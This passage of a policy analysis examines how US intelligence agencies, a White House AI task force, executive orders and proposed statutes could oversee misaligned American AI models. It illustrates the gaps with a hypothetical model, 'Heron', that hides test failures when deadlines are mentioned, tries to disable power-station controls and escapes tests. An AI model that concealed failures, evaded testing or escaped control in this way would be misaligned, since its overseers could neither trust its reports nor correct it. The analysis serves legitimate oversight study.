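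### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new group called the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The members also include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Two outsiders, the investor David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, also take part.

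The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, it commissioned a study from the President's science advisers on three kinds of risk, of which "model control and accountability" is the closest to misalignment.

The group also decided to develop ways for AI developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) "and other issues". NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reported that, according to the White House, the group did not discuss any new laws. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that Michael described progress in November on national standards for reporting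 safety incidents. The meeting with the accord's signatories followed in December.

None of this gives the group power to collect anything. Trump says its task is to "coordinate the Federal Government's engagement" with AI companies and others, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. Under its charter, the group is to recommend improvements to the federal response under existing authorities, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

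If Heron's developer refuses Clayton's request for its training records, the group cannot subpoena them. Some of its members run agencies that can compel companies, but the group does not gain those agencies' powers. The FTC, for instance, can order a company to report on its business, but the order has to come from the commission and serve the commission's own purposes. Clayton's office may collect information only openly or from public sources.

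Clayton's regular job gives him influence over what other agencies collect. Section 1.3 of *Executive Order 12333* lets the Director set their priorities and assign them tasks, but he must follow the law and give "full consideration of the rights of United States persons". He can tell the NSA to collect more intelligence on foreign AI laboratories, but he cannot send it to study Heron's hidden test failures just by calling them a priority.

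He can also see much of what other agencies already have. The order generally requires departments to give the Director information relevant to national security, unless the law, the President or the Attorney General excludes it. So if CAISSI learned that Heron had tried to disable a power station's controls, Clayton could ask for the results. A developer that chose CAISSI to keep its records away from the intelligence agencies should check what its agreement allows if the Director asks for them.

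Criminal investigations could become another channel. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which includes the FBI and serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It could then pass only some of what it learned to Clayton. For example, grand jury rules let prosecutors share foreign intelligence with intelligence officials, but a case about an American model with no foreign connection would not contain any.

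Some critics object that the group has too little power. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Others may worry more about who leads it. Clayton now leads "broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions" (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), an unusual job for the head of the intelligence agencies.

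Clayton's supporters can point to his time as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, where he oversaw an industry that partly regulates itself. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) found that Washington had mostly viewed his work favorably so far. A coordinator who knows what the agencies can do may also stop five departments from asking a developer for the same logs. But these arguments support choosing Clayton, and his successor might have spent a whole career in espionage.

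### How the foreign investment committee divides the work

Congress has dealt with a similar problem before. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee, and the President can block a purchase.

The committee needs to know what the intelligence agencies know about the buyer. Its statute therefore requires the Director of National Intelligence to analyse the threat from each deal, normally within 30 days, and to seek the views of the relevant agencies. But the Director has no vote and "shall serve no policy role on the Committee" beyond providing that analysis.

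Suppose an investment fund from the Gulf wants to buy a controlling stake in Heron's developer. The Director might report that the fund's chairman has close ties to a foreign intelligence service. The Treasury and the other voting members would then decide whether to clear the deal, impose conditions or recommend that the President block it. The Director could not argue that the deal should be blocked to keep American AI companies in American hands.

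This separation protects the analysis as well as the company. An official who has already argued for a policy has a reason to find threats that support it. In the Super Intelligence Force, the same person oversees the intelligence and leads the policy discussion, so it is harder to tell whether a warning about a developer is based on the evidence or on that person's policy position.

The President could copy the CFIUS arrangement without waiting for Congress by having a civilian department chair the group and leaving Clayton to brief it on threats. The fit would be imperfect because CFIUS reviews deals with foreign buyers, so the Director always has a foreign subject to analyse. If a fault in Heron were purely domestic, he might be able to report only that he had found no sign of foreign tampering, though a developer might still find that useful.

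### Changing Order 12333

A President could remove some of the limits on studying Heron by rewriting Executive Order 12333, which he can do without Congress, but the limits set by statutes and the Constitution would remain.

| Limit | Could a new executive order lift it? |
|---|---|
| The NSA has no general mission to study misalignment in American models | Yes |
| The NSA and the CIA may not collect foreign intelligence at home to learn about a US person's domestic activities | Yes |
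| Agency staff must generally disclose their affiliation when they join an organisation | Yes |
| The CIA may not perform internal security functions | No, the National Security Act forbids it |
| Surveillance under FISA needs a foreign target | No, Congress would have to amend FISA |
| A company generally may not volunteer its customers' chats | No, the Stored Communications Act forbids it |
| Officials generally need a warrant to search a company's private offices without its consent | No, the Fourth Amendment requires it |

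The agencies would also need new Attorney General procedures to match the new order. Section 3.3 requires the agencies to make these procedures available to the congressional intelligence committees, which could object to them but not veto them.

Amending Order 12333 would add little to what the NSA can do with a developer's agreement, because a separate order can assign the testing, as Order 14409 did for hacking. The amendment would matter mainly if the NSA wanted to study a company that had refused or did not know it was being studied. The President cannot create a power to compel the company, so the NSA would have to rely on methods such as secret sources and undisclosed staff.

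Supporters could answer that the government most needs to look when a developer may be hiding a model it can no longer control. They could propose a narrow amendment that would require the Attorney General's approval each time and notice to the company afterwards. But the FBI can already investigate if the developer's conduct might be criminal. If the conduct is dangerous but legal, the country needs a law that lets someone inspect the company openly. Secret collection is a poor substitute, because an undisclosed NSA officer who found the model could hardly order the developer to switch it off.

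It is also unclear how firmly the order binds a President who leaves it in place. In December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, described to the Senate secret opinions he had read by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. According to his declassified notes, the office had concluded that "an executive order cannot limit a President". In its view, a President could depart from an order without issuing a new one, and by doing so had not violated the old order but had "modified or waived it".

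This has some logic, since it seems odd that a President who can revoke an order cannot make an exception to it. Whitehouse objected to the secrecy. The published order would formally remain in effect, and Congress and the public would go on believing that the agencies were following it.

The courts have not settled the point. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the executive branch had to obey a regulation protecting the Watergate special prosecutor while it remained in force. But the Attorney General had issued that regulation under authority from Congress, and it had the force of law. Order 12333 is mostly the President's instruction to his own staff, and a company cannot sue to enforce it.

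Whitehouse was especially worried about Americans abroad, because section 2.5 of the order was then their main protection against surveillance by their own government. Congress added a statutory protection in 2008, but it lapsed with the rest of FISA's Title VII in June 2026. So if the Office of Legal Counsel was right, a President could now secretly waive section 2.5 for an American AI engineer traveling abroad, and the engineer would probably never find out. The Fourth Amendment would still apply, and the National Security Act would still require the President to keep the intelligence committees informed.

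### An Act of Congress

A statute could give a civilian regulator the power to inspect American models, even when no one suspects a crime or a foreign spy. The intelligence agencies would receive some of the regulator's findings but would not run the inspections.

The regulator would need the power to demand records, test models before release and question staff, and the developer would need a way to object. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that let police inspect hotel guest records on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. The Court has allowed looser rules for a few heavily regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines, but AI developers are not yet among them. An Act that let inspectors enter on demand and penalized developers for refusing, without a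 chance for prior review, might therefore be struck down.

Suppose the regulator demands Heron's training records, and a judge rejects the developer's objection. The inspectors find that Heron hides failures whenever its instructions mention a deadline. They send the NSA a two-page description of the flaw, without the weights, the engineers' names or any customer's chats. The NSA can then check whether the copy of Heron on a military network does the same. The Act could also let the NSA warn the regulator if it knew that a foreign service was exploiting the flaw, and forbid the NSA to ask the regulator to collect anything for it.

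The regulator can leave personal information out of the findings it shares with the agencies, which is safer than sending everything and auditing the searches later. This would answer civil liberties groups, who could cite the FBI's improper searches of Section 702 data as a good reason to distrust the sharing. The Act would also have to list what the agencies could use the findings for. Otherwise the NSA could use a report on how Heron escapes from a test as a guide to breaking into someone else's network.

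Congress has tried a version of this with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets companies voluntarily send technical signs of an attack to the Department of Homeland Security, which passes them to other departments, including Defense. Companies must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat, and the Act limits what officials may do with the rest. Because the Act does not require a foreign attacker, a developer could use it to share the technical traces of an escaped agent's attack, but the Act would not cover Heron's hidden test failures. In November CNA reported that the law was due to expire in December.

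The government may already have some power to compel developers. De Mooy mentions the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct parts of industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results, in an order President Trump has since revoked. Another President could try a similar order, but the law's power to demand information is meant for assessing the country's industrial capacity, and a developer could argue that it does not cover routine inspections for misalignment.

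Several bills would give the government a firmer legal basis for oversight. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 includes transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to De Mooy. It sets the threshold for the largest models at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. For misalignment, this threshold has one advantage over Order 14409's secret test of hacking ability, because a developer knows before training starts that its model will reach it, even if the developer never plans to release the model. But De Mooy warns that further training can change what a model does with little additional computing power, so a smaller model could become dangerous without reaching the threshold.

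The AI Incident Reporting Act is narrower. It would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. That would help Congress learn about the next escaped agent from an official instead of a newspaper. But telling Congress about an incident doesn't give an agency power to investigate it, and the report would come too late to prevent that incident.

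An older proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, goes further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, and it would create a testing programme at the Energy Department that explicitly covers loss of control. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights, and a developer that released an advanced model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department has secure laboratories and scientists with security clearances, but it also has its own intelligence office, so the bill would need a clear rule on whether that office could see the weights.

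The main objection to any such Act is that it would slow American developers while their Chinese competitors carried on. Trump has made this argument against more regulation generally. The argument is stronger against requiring approval for every release than against letting inspectors read the records of a model that is already misbehaving. Another objection is that a new regulator would not understand the technology. While it hired its own analysts, it could borrow some from the NSA under section 2.6, on the same terms as CAISSI.

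Both of the 2026 bills were still pending in August, and KUNR noted that Congress had passed no broad AI law by early October. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January must be reintroduced. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate the AI companies, which could build support for a law, but Trump could veto it and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. Trump's own task force may complicate the politics, because its charter asks it to examine whether developers should have a legal duty to report breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Its answer is due about six weeks after the new Congress begins.
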